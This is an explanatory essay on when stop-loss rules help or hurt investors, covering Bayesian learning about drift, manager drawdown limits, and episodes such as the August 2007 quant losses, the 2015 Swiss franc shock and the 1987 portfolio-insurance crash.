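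The economist Eric Falkenstein argues on his blog, Falkenblog, that when an investor knows an asset's expected return, a stop can only change how long the investor earns it. When the expected return is unknown, giving up after a loss can be sensible, even if the size of the loss is arbitrary. Falkenstein compares the problem to hiring a secretary by interviewing candidates one at a time. The employer should settle sooner if interviews cost more, and search longer if the candidates differ more. An investor trying out strategies also incurs costs, including losses, to learn about them, and needs a rule for when to move on.

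### Two possible drifts

Falkenblog sketches a case in which a strategy's drift is either +μ (a good strategy) or −μ (a bad one). Suppose that μ is 10% a year, sigma is 10% a year, and the owner starts out 90% confident that the strategy is good. The owner keeps the position the same size, so returns add up instead of compounding. If x is the cumulative return since the start, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the strategy is good = 9 × exp(2μx/σ²) = 9 × exp(20x)

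The 9 comes from the starting odds of 90% to 10%. The exponential is how many times more likely the return x is under the good drift than under the bad one. Time does not appear in the formula because the two drifts are equally far from zero, so a 10% loss is equally strong evidence whether it took two months or two years.

| Cumulative return | Chance that the strategy is good | Expected drift per year |
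|---|---|---|
| +10% | 99% | +9.7% |
| 0% | 90% | +8.0% |
| −5% | 77% | +5.4% |
| −10% | 55% | +1.0% |
| −11% | 50% | 0% |
| −15% | 31% | −3.8% |
| −20% | 14% | −7.2% |

A stop at −11% eventually ends every bad strategy, after 1.1 years on average, and one good strategy in nine. Because good strategies are nine times as common as bad ones at the start, half of the strategies it ends are good.

If sigma is 20% instead of 10%, the expected drift doesn't reach zero until the strategy has lost 44%, which takes a bad strategy 4.4 years on average. The stop still ends one good strategy in nine, but finding out that a strategy is bad costs four times as much.

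The $100 million portfolio has an annual sigma of about 16%. If its drift relative to the safe asset is either +5% or −5% a year, a 5% fall lowers the chance that the drift is positive only from 90% to 88%. The expected drift reaches zero only after a loss of about 55%. The owner therefore can't justify a 5% stop as a way to detect a negative drift.

### How deep the stop should be

In the example with a sigma of 10%, selling for good at −11% doesn't raise the expected profit. The expected drift at that point is zero, so the owner expects to earn the same whether they sell or hold. A stop raises the expected profit only if it waits until the expected drift is clearly negative. The table shows the effect over ten years, as a percentage of the position. Without a stop, the expected profit is 80%.

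| Stop level | Good strategies it eventually ends | Change in expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 37% | −22 points |
| −11% | 11% | 0 |
| −15% | 5% | +5 |
| −20% | 2% | +7 |
| −25% | 0.7% | +7 |

The harm from a tight stop is far larger than the benefit from a deep one, because a tight stop ends so many good strategies. The deep stops in the table also require an owner who can afford a 25% loss.

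The owner can do better by tracking the strategy on paper after selling. If buying back costs nothing, the best policy is to hold the strategy whenever its expected drift is positive, which means selling at −11% and buying back when the paper return rises above that level. If a good strategy hits the stop, the owner then gives it up only temporarily. With trading costs, the owner would need to leave a gap between the two levels to avoid trading repeatedly.

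This is consistent with Kaminski and Lo's result for independent returns, which assumes that the investor knows the drift. In the two-drift example, returns are also independent given the drift, but an owner who doesn't know the drift learns something about future returns from each past one. For that owner, the returns of any two years have a correlation of 0.26. This correlation wouldn't appear in the record of a single strategy, whose drift never changes, but it would appear across many strategies, because those that did badly in one year would tend to do badly in the next. The stopping premium can therefore be positive without momentum in prices.

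### Selling before a deadline

Investors rarely believe that drift can take only two values. *Optimal liquidation of an asset under drift uncertainty* (Ekström and Vaicenavicius, 2015) allows for almost any initial beliefs about it. The seller in the model owns one asset, must sell all of it by a fixed date and wants the highest expected price. The seller updates the estimated drift as the price moves.

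They prove that the seller should sell the first time this estimate falls to a certain boundary. The boundary is never above zero, never falls as time passes, and reaches zero at the deadline. If the estimate is only slightly negative and plenty of time remains, the seller should wait, because later prices may show that the drift is positive, and if they don't, the seller can still sell then. As the deadline approaches, the seller has less time to profit from good news and so should sell at a less negative estimate.

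When the seller's beliefs are spread over many possible drifts, a fast loss lowers the estimated drift more than a slow loss of the same size. Suppose those beliefs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points a year, and the asset's sigma is 20%. After a 10% loss, the estimated drift is about −41% a year if the loss took a month, but −9% if it took a year.

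Ekström and Vaicenavicius compare their seller, who learns from prices, with one who decides at the start whether to sell at once or at the deadline. Learning raised the expected sale price by up to 10% for some plausible settings. The beliefs were very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. That much uncertainty might suit a newly listed company, which has no price history. Over their first year of trading, Amazon shares had an estimated drift of +168% and those of the telephone company Vonage −129%. But both are famous cases, and a drift estimated from one year of data has a standard error as large as sigma, which was 83% for Amazon and 70% for Vonage.

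The result relies on strong assumptions. The drift is unknown but constant, volatility is known and constant, and the price moves without jumps. The seller has no trading costs, cares only about the expected price and can't buy back. These simplifications are reasonable for showing how learning affects a sale, but they exclude sudden rises in volatility and strategies that used to work but have stopped working.

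*Asset liquidation under drift uncertainty and regime-switching volatility* (Vaicenavicius, 2018) lets volatility switch between known levels. With two possible drifts, and volatility that moves only between neighbouring levels, the boundary is higher when volatility is higher, so the seller should give up at a less negative estimate of drift. This is because the seller learns less from noisy prices and so has less reason to wait. However, it takes a larger loss to bring the estimate down that far in a volatile market, which is consistent with the earlier result that doubling sigma moved the zero-drift level from −11% to −44%.

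An investor who can sell in stages doesn't need a single stop level. In *Portfolio choice, portfolio liquidation, and portfolio transition under drift uncertainty*, Bismuth, Guéant and Pu (2016) model an investor who learns about the drift while trading and adjusts the position gradually because trading quickly is costly. If trading is free and the investor has logarithmic utility, the best position is proportional to the expected drift. In the two-drift example, the investor would hold 67% of the original position once the strategy has lost 5%, 12% once it has lost 10%, and nothing once it has lost 11%.

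All these calculations start from assumed beliefs. In *Determining Optimal Stop-Loss Thresholds via Bayesian Analysis of Drawdown Distributions*, Zambelli (2016) tries to derive the stop level from past trades instead. The tested strategy bought a share or fund when its price was above its average over the last 20 hours, and sold when the price fell below it. Zambelli grouped past trades by their deepest drawdown, worked out how the trades in each group had ended, and set a trailing stop at the depth that would have given the highest expected return.

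On 114 US shares and funds from October 2014 to July 2016, the strategy did better with this stop than without one in only 52% of cases, and the average effect was slightly negative. A second version, which used more simulated trades, did better in 57% of cases and raised the final value by 0.65% on average. That is 65 of the 114 cases, only eight more than an even split, and many of the shares moved together, so the result is weak support for Zambelli's claim that the merit of the approach is "undeniable". The example suggests that even someone with hundreds of trades per asset may struggle to find a stop level that helps.

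### When the model fails but the drift is unchanged

In the two-drift example, a loss is relevant to the decision because both explanations concern drift. But a very unusual loss may be evidence about sigma, or about something the model left out. After the $100 million portfolio's five-sigma day, the owner's probability that the normal model had failed rose from 1% to 97%. Yet if the drift is either +5% or −5% a year, the same 5% fall lowers the chance of a positive drift by only two percentage points. The owner can therefore be almost certain that the model is wrong and still know little more than before about whether to expect a profit.

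The right response depends on how the model failed. If sigma has doubled and the drift is still positive, selling everything gives up expected profit, but the position is riskier than the owner intended. An owner with a fixed VaR limit would have to halve the position. If the drift was never positive, or has disappeared, the owner should sell. If forced selling by other investors has pushed the price too low, the expected return may be higher than before the fall.

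### August 2007

Hedge funds that traded shares with quantitative models faced this problem in August 2007, during the week that prompted David Viniar's remark about 25-sigma moves. Khandani and Lo (2007) studied it in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day the strategy bought US shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better, with equal amounts on each side. It made money when these differences reversed, and the overall market's direction had little effect on it.

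In 2006, the strategy's returns had a daily standard deviation of 0.52%. On Tuesday 7 August 2007 it lost 1.16%, then 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, a three-day loss of 7.6 standard deviations. On Friday it gained 5.92%, and over the whole week it lost only 0.43%.

Funds used borrowed money to increase such returns. Khandani and Lo describe one arrangement in which $25 million of capital supports $100 million of purchases and $100 million of bets on falling prices. The table applies the strategy's daily returns to a fund with this arrangement, ignoring trading costs.

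| What the fund did | Result from 7 to 10 August | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the full position | −$0.9 million | −4% |
| Halved it after Wednesday | −$2.5 million | −10% |
| Closed it after Wednesday | −$4.0 million | −16% |
| Closed it after Thursday | −$6.9 million | −27% |

A fund that closed its position avoided any later losses but made its existing loss permanent. Khandani and Lo report that many real funds had cut their positions by Friday and so missed part of the rebound.

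A fund that used the two-drift method would also have sold, just before the strategy gained 5.92%. Suppose the fund thought the strategy's drift was either +0.15% a day, its average in 2006, or −0.15%, and started 90% confident in the positive figure. With a daily sigma of 0.52%, the three-day loss of 6.85% would have lowered that confidence to 0.4%.

The method went wrong because neither of its explanations fit the loss, which was about eight sigma from the result expected of a good strategy and about seven from that expected of a bad one. Bayes' rule favoured the bad strategy because the loss was less improbable under it. A loss of 11% over a year is about what a strategy with a drift of −10% should produce, but the same loss in one day is about 17 sigma under either drift in the original example. After such a one-day loss, the owner should look for another explanation before concluding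 anything about drift.

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or trading desk was quickly selling a similar portfolio, perhaps to meet demands from lenders after losses elsewhere. Stock and bond markets were fairly calm on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market fall doesn't explain the losses. The quick rebound also fits forced selling. But Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative because they had no access to the funds' records.

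The rebound also looks more reliable in hindsight than it would have at the time. Nobody knew on Wednesday that prices would fall for only one more day, and a fund that sold then avoided Thursday's loss. *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a later paper with the same main title, simulates a high-frequency market-making strategy that also lost money that week but was profitable before and after. However, its simulations of portfolios built on five measures used to value shares suggest that the Friday rebound did not end the losses for every strategy, because the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year.

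The strategy's record over many years gave better evidence that its drift was declining. In the 2007 simulation, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.15% in 2006, before trading costs, which would have been very large. A stop-loss rule wouldn't have reacted to this decline, because the strategy was still making money. It would have reacted to the three days in August, which were much weaker evidence about long-run drift.

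### Cutting to survive

An investor may need to sell after a loss even if the strategy's expected return is still high. The fund with $25 million of capital had about $18 million left after Thursday. If its lender still required $25 of capital for every $100 on each side, the fund could have held only about $73 million on each side. It would have had to cut its position by more than a quarter, whatever return it expected on Friday.

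Some investors set themselves a drawdown limit, such as never letting a portfolio fall below 80% of its highest value. In 1993 Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou showed that an investor with such a limit who wants to maximise long-run growth should keep the amount in risky assets at a constant multiple of the cushion. The cushion is the difference between the portfolio's current value and the lowest value allowed.

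The $100 million portfolio with a floor of $80 million has a cushion of $20 million. If the owner invests five times the cushion in risky assets, the whole $100 million is in risky assets at the start. After a 5% fall, the portfolio is worth $95 million and the cushion is $15 million, so the owner should sell $20 million of risky assets and keep $75 million. An owner who put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million has to make the same sale to keep a leverage of five.

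This policy works like a gradual stop. The owner sells after losses and buys back after gains, even when they know that returns are independent and the drift is positive. They give up some expected profit to make sure they can continue. The adjustments get stronger as the floor gets closer, so an owner who starts with a smaller position will have to sell less in a crisis.

A fund's investors can impose a limit too. The book chapter *Drawdown Control* notes that investors often take money out of a hedge fund once its maximum drawdown crosses some threshold. If investors will leave after a 20% drawdown, a strategy that would recover from a 25% drawdown may be useless to the fund. The fund then has a reason to cut its position well before the drawdown reaches 20%, even if its managers are right about the strategy.

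### Deciding before the loss

A stop can also be useful because the person judging a loss is often the one who designed the strategy, and may rely on the same model that failed to predict the loss. In the two-drift example, an owner who is 90% confident at the start reaches an expected drift of zero after an 11% loss. An owner who is 99% confident gets there after a 23% loss, one who is 99.9% confident after about 35%, and one who is certain never does. The owner can guard against this by choosing a stop level in advance, while still willing to admit that the strategy may be bad.

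People also find it hard to sell at a loss. They tend to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost, a pattern called the disposition effect. Terrance Odean found in 1998 that customers of a US discount broker were about one and a half times as likely to sell a stock showing a gain as one showing a loss. A professional trader who earns a percentage of profits and expects to be dismissed anyway may have another reason to hold on, because he or she has little to lose by waiting for a recovery.

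An industry commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2025) recommends stops partly because a systematic framework can reduce biases such as the disposition effect, the reluctance to sell losing investments. This is plausible, but the commentary doesn't show that investors who use stops earn more than they would have without them. Overcoming the reluctance to sell helps only if the losing investments go on to do badly. If they recover, as a value investor expects, a rule that forces a sale will cost money.

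A commitment also has to be hard to break. If a trader can cancel the stop as the price approaches it, the exit still depends on how confident the trader feels that day. A limit that someone else enforces avoids this problem, which may be why the clearest examples come from firms that manage many traders.

### Replacing managers

A firm with many traders can set tighter limits than the owner of a single strategy. It will give up on more good strategies, but each one costs less to replace. In the two-drift example, with future profits discounted at 10% a year, an owner who has nothing else to invest in after stopping gets the highest expected profit from a stop at about −26%. If the owner can instead switch to a new strategy that also has a 90% chance of being good, the best stop is at about −11% when switching costs 5% of the position, and at about −6% when it costs 1%.

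On Falkenblog, Falkenstein gives the hedge fund Millennium as an example. He had heard that it dismissed traders who lost 3% of their starting capital, which he considers harsh but reasonable for a firm with hundreds of traders of uncertain ability. That figure is hearsay, and it is much stricter than the one reported by the Wall Street Journal, which wrote that a manager will probably lose the job after a 7.5% loss.

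A good manager is much more likely to hit a tight stop-loss limit than a loose one. Suppose a manager's returns have a drift of 5% and a volatility of 5% a year, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 1. The chance of ever being down 3% from the start is 30%, compared with 5% for being down 7.5%. A manager with no ability (zero drift) will eventually reach both limits.

Limits measured from the highest point reached are stricter, because past gains don't count. Suppose the strategy in the two-drift example gains 30% and then gives back 11 points. It is still up 19%, so it is more than 99% likely to be good, but an 11% drawdown limit would end it. Any strategy will breach a fixed drawdown limit if it runs long enough. A good strategy breaches this one after 2.9 years on average, and a bad one after about eight months.

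Ignoring past gains makes sense if a manager can lose the ability to outperform. Van Hemert and colleagues argue that drawdown rules are particularly useful for detecting managers who used to outperform and no longer can. This can happen because markets change, competitors copy the strategy, key staff leave or the fund grows too large. A record that was excellent until last year is then poor evidence about next year, and a rule that focuses on recent losses may work better than one that counts every year equally.

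But good managers also have large drawdowns. LeCompte's *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric* summarises the paper's simulations. For a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and annual volatility of 10%, these are the chances of reaching each drawdown at some point in ten years.

| Drawdown | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97.1% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 30% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 1.5% |

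A firm that dismissed every such manager at a 20% drawdown would dismiss 43% of them within a decade, although none had lost any ability. These figures assume that monthly returns are independent and normally distributed. In simulations based on actual US stock returns since 1926, the chance of a 20% drawdown is 55%.

LeCompte reports that the limit should deepen as the manager's record gets longer, because the chance of a deep drawdown grows with time. The paper's example rule halves the manager's allocation, rather than ending it, once the drawdown passes the limit, and restores the full allocation when the manager has recovered half the loss. A deepening limit looks better than a fixed one, but the evidence comes from simulations, not from the records of real managers. LeCompte adds that investors may find it hard to accept ever deeper losses.

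Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, point out that managers and investors underestimate how long and deep drawdowns can be for a given Sharpe ratio. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, find that some firms using stop-loss limits dismiss up to three times as many skilful managers as they intend, because they wrongly assume that returns are independent and normal. If one bad month makes another more likely, losses build up further than these firms expect.

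A firm can make a similar mistake even when returns are independent and normal. If a good manager's returns have a mean and standard deviation of 10% a year, the loss the manager has a 5% chance of exceeding at a given moment peaks at 6.8% after about eight months and falls to zero after 2.7 years. The recovery takes three times as long as the fall, a pattern called the "triple penance". A firm that sets its limit at 6.8% might expect to dismiss 5% of its good managers, but it would dismiss 26%, because a manager is dismissed if the loss reaches the limit at any time.

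Evidence from real funds is mixed. Yan and Riley (2022), in *Maximum Drawdown as Predictor of Mutual Fund Performance and Flows*, found that a mutual fund's past drawdowns are informative about its manager's skill. Among funds with fairly strong past returns, those with low maximum drawdowns later earned 2.4% a year more than their risk would explain. This supports using drawdowns to choose between successful funds, but Yan and Riley didn't test a rule for dismissing managers at a set loss.

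Research Affiliates' *Folly Of Hiring Winners & Firing Losers* argues that investors should often hire managers who have recently done badly, because such managers tend to hold assets that have become cheap, which improves their prospects. The firm sells investment advice based on buying cheap assets, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But another version of the article, *The folly of hiring winners and firing losers*, says that bad performance should usually be grounds for immediate dismissal if the manager's assets have *not* become much cheaper. So the same loss can justify either hiring or dismissing a manager, depending on what caused it.

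### Whether a review would do better

If the right response to a loss depends on its cause, a firm could use a full review instead of a mechanical rule. A reviewer can check whether the assets have become cheaper, whether similar funds are losing money and whether the strategy's original reasoning still holds, while a stop-loss rule uses only the size of the loss. In August 2007, a good reviewer might have noticed that quantitative share funds were losing heavily while other markets were quiet, and concluded that forced selling was likely.

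In principle, this objection is right. A reviewer with good judgement can follow the rule when nothing else is known and depart from it when there is a good reason. After an 11% loss in the two-drift example, the strategy has an even chance of being good, so any review that is better than a coin toss helps.

The reviewer needs much better judgement after a larger loss. At −20%, the strategy has only a 14% chance of being good. A reviewer's approval then justifies keeping it only if the reviewer is at least six times as likely to approve a good strategy as a bad one. A reviewer who approves 95% of good strategies and 40% of bad ones falls well short of this. Someone who shares the trader's model could easily approve that many bad strategies, because each time the price gap widens, it can look like a better opportunity.

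A review also takes time. If the fund keeps its full position during a week-long review, the losses may bankrupt it before the review ends. If the fund sells first, it may miss the recovery. In August 2007 the simulated strategy made back most of its loss on the day after the last large fall. An investor without leverage can usually wait for the review, but a fund can't if another bad day would bankrupt it.

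A firm can cut part of the position automatically and then ask someone who didn't design the strategy to decide what to do with the rest. Millennium reportedly halves a manager's capital after a 5% loss, which leaves room for such a review. The automatic cut keeps the firm solvent if the reviewer is slow or wrong, and the remaining position earns something if prices recover. The reviewer should have to give a specific reason for restoring the position, such as evidence that a competitor was forced to sell, and a larger loss should require a stronger reason.

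## When a stop fails or deepens the loss

A stop-loss rule keeps a fund solvent only if the fund sells near the planned price. If it does, the rule has an advantage over any statistical model of losses, because the owner doesn't need to know how likely a very large loss is or how bad it could be.

### A cap on losses without a model of the tail

Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, build a theory of investing on this advantage. Their investor knows little about the distribution of returns but can limit losses by using stops or options, or by choosing what to hold. For example, someone who keeps 80% of a portfolio in a safe asset can't lose more than 20%, whichever model of returns is right. The other 20% can go into something very risky. They call this combination a "barbell".

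The investor sets a loss level K, the probability ε of losing at least that much, and the average loss m when that happens. Apart from these numbers and an expected return, the investor assumes as little as possible by choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which is the least informative one that fits. With losses written as positive numbers, its tail beyond K is

P(loss of at least x) = ε × exp(−(x − K) / (m − K))

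With a perfect stop, every loss that reaches K ends at K. The average of those losses, m, then equals K, and the tail of the distribution shrinks to a spike at K. Geman and colleagues note that the results depend on how accurately the stop is executed.

The formula's estimates depend heavily on the average loss when the stop is triggered. Suppose the $100 million portfolio has a 10% chance of hitting a 5% stop in any month. The table shows how the estimate for a 20% loss, which would wipe out an owner with a leverage of five, changes with that average.

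| Average loss when the stop is triggered | Chance of losing 20% or more in a month |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 7% | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 |

Even with the correct average loss, the formula can understate the chance of a large one. Suppose 49 stops in 50 sell at exactly −5%, and the other sells at −20% after a price gap. The average loss is 5.3%, which looks like excellent execution. With that average, the formula puts the chance that a triggered stop loses 20% at less than 1 in 10^21, but the actual chance is 1 in 50. Over ten triggered stops, the chance of at least one such sale is 18%.

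The claim is therefore correct if the exit is certain. If it isn't, the owner needs to know how large gaps can be and how often they occur, and has as little data on this as someone estimating the tail of returns.

### What a stop does to the other outcomes

Taleb shared a paper called "Trading With a Stop" in December 2025. According to energys@Andy (2026), in *New paper by the author of Black Swan*, he argues that a stop takes losses that would have varied in size and concentrates them at one price. Mathematicians call this spike a Dirac mass. The investor accepts a high chance of a small loss to avoid a small chance of an enormous one.

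The size of the spike follows from a formula in Acar and Toffel (2000), in *Stop-loss and Investment Returns*, who credit an early web page of Taleb's. For a stop at return a, over one year with drift μ and volatility σ,

P(stop is hit) = Φ((a − μ)/σ) + exp(2μa/σ²) × Φ((a + μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the chance that the position would have ended the year below the stop anyway. The second is the chance that it touches the stop and would then have recovered to end the year above it. The spike therefore contains recoveries as well as large losses.

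If drift is zero, the two terms are equal, so the stop doubles the chance of losing 5% or more. The table applies the formula to the $100 million portfolio with an annual sigma of 15.8%, assuming the owner doesn't buy back during the year.

| Result for the year | Without a stop | With a 5% stop that always sells at −5% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of more than 5% | 38% | 0% |
| Loss of exactly 5% | 0% | 75% |
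| Smaller loss | 12% | 1% |
| Gain | 50% | 24% |

The stop turns about half of the profitable years into losing ones, but it also lowers the standard deviation of the annual result from 15.8% to 10.2% and prevents every loss above 5%. The claim in the summary by energys@Andy that a stop does not reduce risk is too strong, since a stop that sells on time does reduce it.

The spike is much smaller for an asset with low volatility and a high return. Acar and Toffel find that, with a drift of 10% a year, a 5% stop has a 1.7% chance of being hit within a year if volatility is 5%, and a 69% chance if volatility is 20%.

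They also tested stops on futures prices from December 1984 to May 2000. Their investor bought each morning and sold at the close, or earlier if the price fell by one daily standard deviation. For S&P 500 futures, the stop triggered on 18% of days, compared with the 31% that a normal distribution implies, and the stop reduced the average annual return from 10.6% to 9.9%. It raised the return on Treasury bond futures from 5.2% to 7.1%, and on yen futures from 0.7% to 2.0%.

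These results leave out trading costs and assume that every stop sells at exactly its level. The bond stop triggered on 24% of days, about 60 times a year, so selling 0.03% below the stop on average would have cancelled its advantage. In the October 1987 crash, S&P 500 futures fell 26.5% between one day's open and close, but the test records a loss of only 1.1%. If the stop had sold at −10% that day, the average return with the stop over the 15 years would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year lower.

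### What a 5% stop is worth in a 20% gap

In theory, a price that moves without jumps reaches a stop level exactly. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) points out that a price can cross a threshold without touching it if it jumps or if someone checks it only at intervals. An owner who checks the price once a day can therefore miss the stop level even in a market that trades continuously.

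The owner who put in $20 million and borrowed $80 million set a stop at a 5% loss. The stop should limit the loss to $5 million, a quarter of the owner's capital. The table shows how much capital remains if the price falls steadily or gaps down by 20%.

| What the price does | Capital left with the stop | Capital left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily by 20% | $15 million | Nothing |
| Gaps down 20% and stays there | Nothing | Nothing |
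| Gaps down 20%, then falls to −30% | Nothing | The owner owes $10 million |
| Gaps down 20%, then recovers to −10% | Nothing | $10 million, if the lender waits |

The stop saves $15 million when the price falls steadily but nothing in the gap. After the gap, it helps if the price keeps falling and hurts if the price recovers.

A tight stop can make a gap more dangerous if the owner uses it to justify a larger position. Traders often set the size of a position by dividing the amount they are willing to lose by the distance to the stop. An owner willing to lose $5 million would hold $100 million with a 5% stop and $500 million with a 1% stop. A 20% gap would cost $20 million on the smaller position and $100 million on the larger one.

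To survive a gap, an investor has to limit leverage. With leverage of L, the investor loses everything in a gap of 1/L, wherever the stop is. If a 20% gap is to cost no more than a quarter of the capital, leverage can't exceed 1.25.

### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer allow the euro to cost less than 1.20 francs. It considered the franc badly overvalued and was prepared to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to enforce this minimum. Someone who bought euros at 1.20 francs could set a stop at 1.19 and expect to lose less than 1%.

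At 9.30 am UK time on 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) dropped its floor on the euro's exchange rate against the franc without warning. Its chairman, Jordan (2015), later explained in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* that the euro had weakened throughout the first half of January, so holding the floor would have required permanent purchases of rapidly increasing size.

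Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data*, reconstructed the day from transaction records. The euro first fell below 1.20 francs 47 seconds after the announcement. It reached a low of 0.85 at 9.49, recovered to about 1.05 by 10.10 and changed little after that. By the evening the franc had gained 14% against the euro, a move of 23 standard deviations based on the previous eight years, though the floor had kept that standard deviation low.

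The loss for an investor with a stop order at 1.19 depended on when the broker found a buyer. The table shows the losses on euros bought at 1.20, based on prices from Cielinska and colleagues.

| When the stop sells | Price in francs | Loss on the position | Loss of capital at a leverage of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the stop | 1.19 | 0.8% | 4% |
| After two minutes | 1.08 | 10% | 50% |
| After seven minutes | 1.01 | 16% | 80% |
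| At the low | 0.85 | 29% | 146% |
| At 10.10 | 1.05 | 12.5% | 63% |

An investor whose stop sold at the low lost more than twice as much as one without a stop who was still holding at 10.10. But an investor with enough leverage had no capital left by then, and the lender might have closed the position at any point. Many private currency traders used far more than five times leverage. At 50 times, even the 12.5% fall costs more than six times the trader's capital.

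Cielinska and colleagues counted 268 forward contracts between euros and francs in the first five minutes, nearly 60 times the usual number, but most were small. Of the eleven large dealers active in the first 20 minutes, only three appeared to be supplying currency to clients. Trading in franc options practically stopped, so it was too late to buy protection. The broker eToro told customers in *Breaking news about the Swiss Franc* that there was "currently no liquidity" in franc markets.

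Computerised traders made trading harder. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018) examined one large trading platform, where algorithms accounted for 60% of euro-franc trading. On the day of the announcement, the algorithms of hedge funds and trading firms took more liquidity than they provided, while manual traders were net providers. Price discrepancies between the euro, franc and dollar became 100 times as frequent, but nobody traded more actively to exploit them. *Judgment day*, a later version of the study (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that the central bank stood aside at first and then helped mainly by signalling its intentions.

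Neither group of researchers could identify stop orders in its data, so it isn't clear how much stops contributed to the fall. Most of the fall from 1.20 to 1.05 probably reflected the end of the floor. The shortage of willing sellers of francs better explains the further drop to 0.85, which reversed within about 20 minutes.

The stops left brokers exposed to the same gap as their clients, and brokers also lost money because clients whose accounts fell below zero often couldn't pay. The US broker FXCM announced that its clients owed it about $225 million, and it needed a $300 million rescue loan. Alpari's British business became insolvent. LeapRate's *Algo traders worsened the Swiss Franc crisis of January 15, 2015* describes the losses at IG and Saxo Bank as large but manageable.

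### When many investors have stops

In the Swiss case, the price jumped because of news. Stops can also cause a sharp fall, since each forced sale lowers the price and may trigger the next stop.

*Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models this process. Let Φ(d) now be the volume of stop orders that a fall of d triggers, and let λ be the effect on the price of selling one unit. If the price falls slightly further, the additional stops push it down by λ times the slope of Φ at that point. A cascade can start where

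λ × Φ′(d) > 1

Suppose selling $1 billion lowers the price by 0.5%, and each 1% fall triggers stops worth $1 billion. An initial 1% fall then causes a further 0.5%, which causes a further 0.25%, and so on, for a total fall of 2%. If each 1% fall triggers $1.8 billion of stops, the total is 10%. At $2 billion or more, the selling sustains itself until the price passes the cluster of stops or new buyers arrive.

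The clustering of stops therefore matters as well as their total volume. A market can absorb $10 billion of stops spread evenly over a 20% range, because the feedback is only 0.25. But if $3 billion of those stops are between 5% and 6% below the current price, the feedback there is 1.5. An investor who looks only at how the market responds to a 2% fall won't detect the cluster.

Stops cluster in practice. Carol Osler, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied 9,655 currency orders worth more than $55 billion at a large bank. Stop-loss orders were concentrated just beyond round numbers, while take-profit orders, which sell after a rise or buy after a fall, were concentrated at the round numbers themselves. A trader who owns dollars might therefore place a stop slightly below 100 yen per dollar.

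In a 2002 study, Osler used this pattern to test for cascades and found that exchange rates moved unusually fast after reaching levels where stops typically cluster. According to the abstract reposted on Daily Speculations, the response to stop-loss orders was larger and lasted longer than the response to take-profit orders. Most of the effects were statistically significant for hours but not for days. Osler concluded that stops sometimes trigger one another in waves, which may help explain the fat tails of exchange-rate returns.

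The comparison with take-profit orders makes this stronger evidence than a link between stops and falling prices would be. Both kinds of order attract attention to particular prices, but only stop-loss orders push the price further in the direction it is already moving. However, the test relied on where stops usually cluster, so other traders who watch the same round numbers may have caused part of the effect. The effect also lasted only hours, so it can't explain a decline that lasts for months.

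Other traders may try to trigger stops deliberately. Al Genubi (2022), in *Stops*, imagines a market with one buyer and one seller, whose stop is at zero. A buyer who can see the stop takes the asset for nothing, and a buyer who can't see it makes lower and lower bids until one reaches it. Real markets have competing buyers, who would normally step in long before zero, but the danger is greater when few people are trading. An owner can keep a stop private by writing down the rule and placing the order only when the price gets there. Other traders then can't see the order, but they may still guess that it is just below a round number.

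### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

The best-known dispute over this kind of selling concerns portfolio insurance, which the finance professors Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein developed to provide the protection of a put option without buying one. A put lets its owner sell at an agreed price. An investor can imitate it by gradually selling shares as the market falls and buying them back as it rises.

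The standard option formula determines how much to sell. To imitate a one-year put with an agreed price 5% below the market, an investor using a sigma of 16% would start with 66% of the full shareholding. The investor would hold 40% after the market fell 10%, and 16% after it fell 20%. Most insurers sold stock index futures instead of shares because it was faster and cheaper.

The method assumes that the investor can trade at every price along the way. An investor who still has 66% of the portfolio in the market when it opens 20% lower loses about 13% of the portfolio before selling anything.

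In January 1988 a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported that portfolio insurance had covered $60–90 billion of shares. The market fell about 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October 1987, and under the insurers' models, this required at least $12 billion of sales. The insurers had sold less than $4 billion by Friday's close, so other investors had good reason to expect heavy selling on Monday.

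On Monday 19 October, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and $2 billion of shares. Their futures sales made up over 40% of that day's volume, excluding market makers' trades. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% and its futures by nearly 29%, so those who sold futures got a worse price than the index implied. The task force concluded that portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds, by selling regardless of price, had helped turn the initial decline into a crash.

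Leland and Rubinstein replied that portfolio insurers had sold only about 0.2% of the value of the US stock market that Monday, and they doubted that such small sales could cause a 20% fall. The economist Richard Roll found that 19 of 23 national markets had fallen by more than 20% in October. Most of these countries had little or no portfolio insurance, and the US decline was among the smallest.

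Roll's comparison is strong evidence that portfolio insurance didn't cause the worldwide crash, but weaker evidence about how much it deepened the US fall on a particular day. The 0.2% figure is not decisive either, because very few shares are available to trade at any moment. Gerard Gennotte and Leland later showed in a model that a small amount of insurance selling can cause a crash if other investors mistake it for selling by people with bad news and therefore demand a lower price before buying.

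The insurers therefore probably made the US market fall faster and further, though it would probably have fallen a long way without them. The failure is clearer for the insurers themselves. Their method had worked in ordinary markets, where one fund's sales made little difference to the price, but it failed when many funds had to make the same sales at once.

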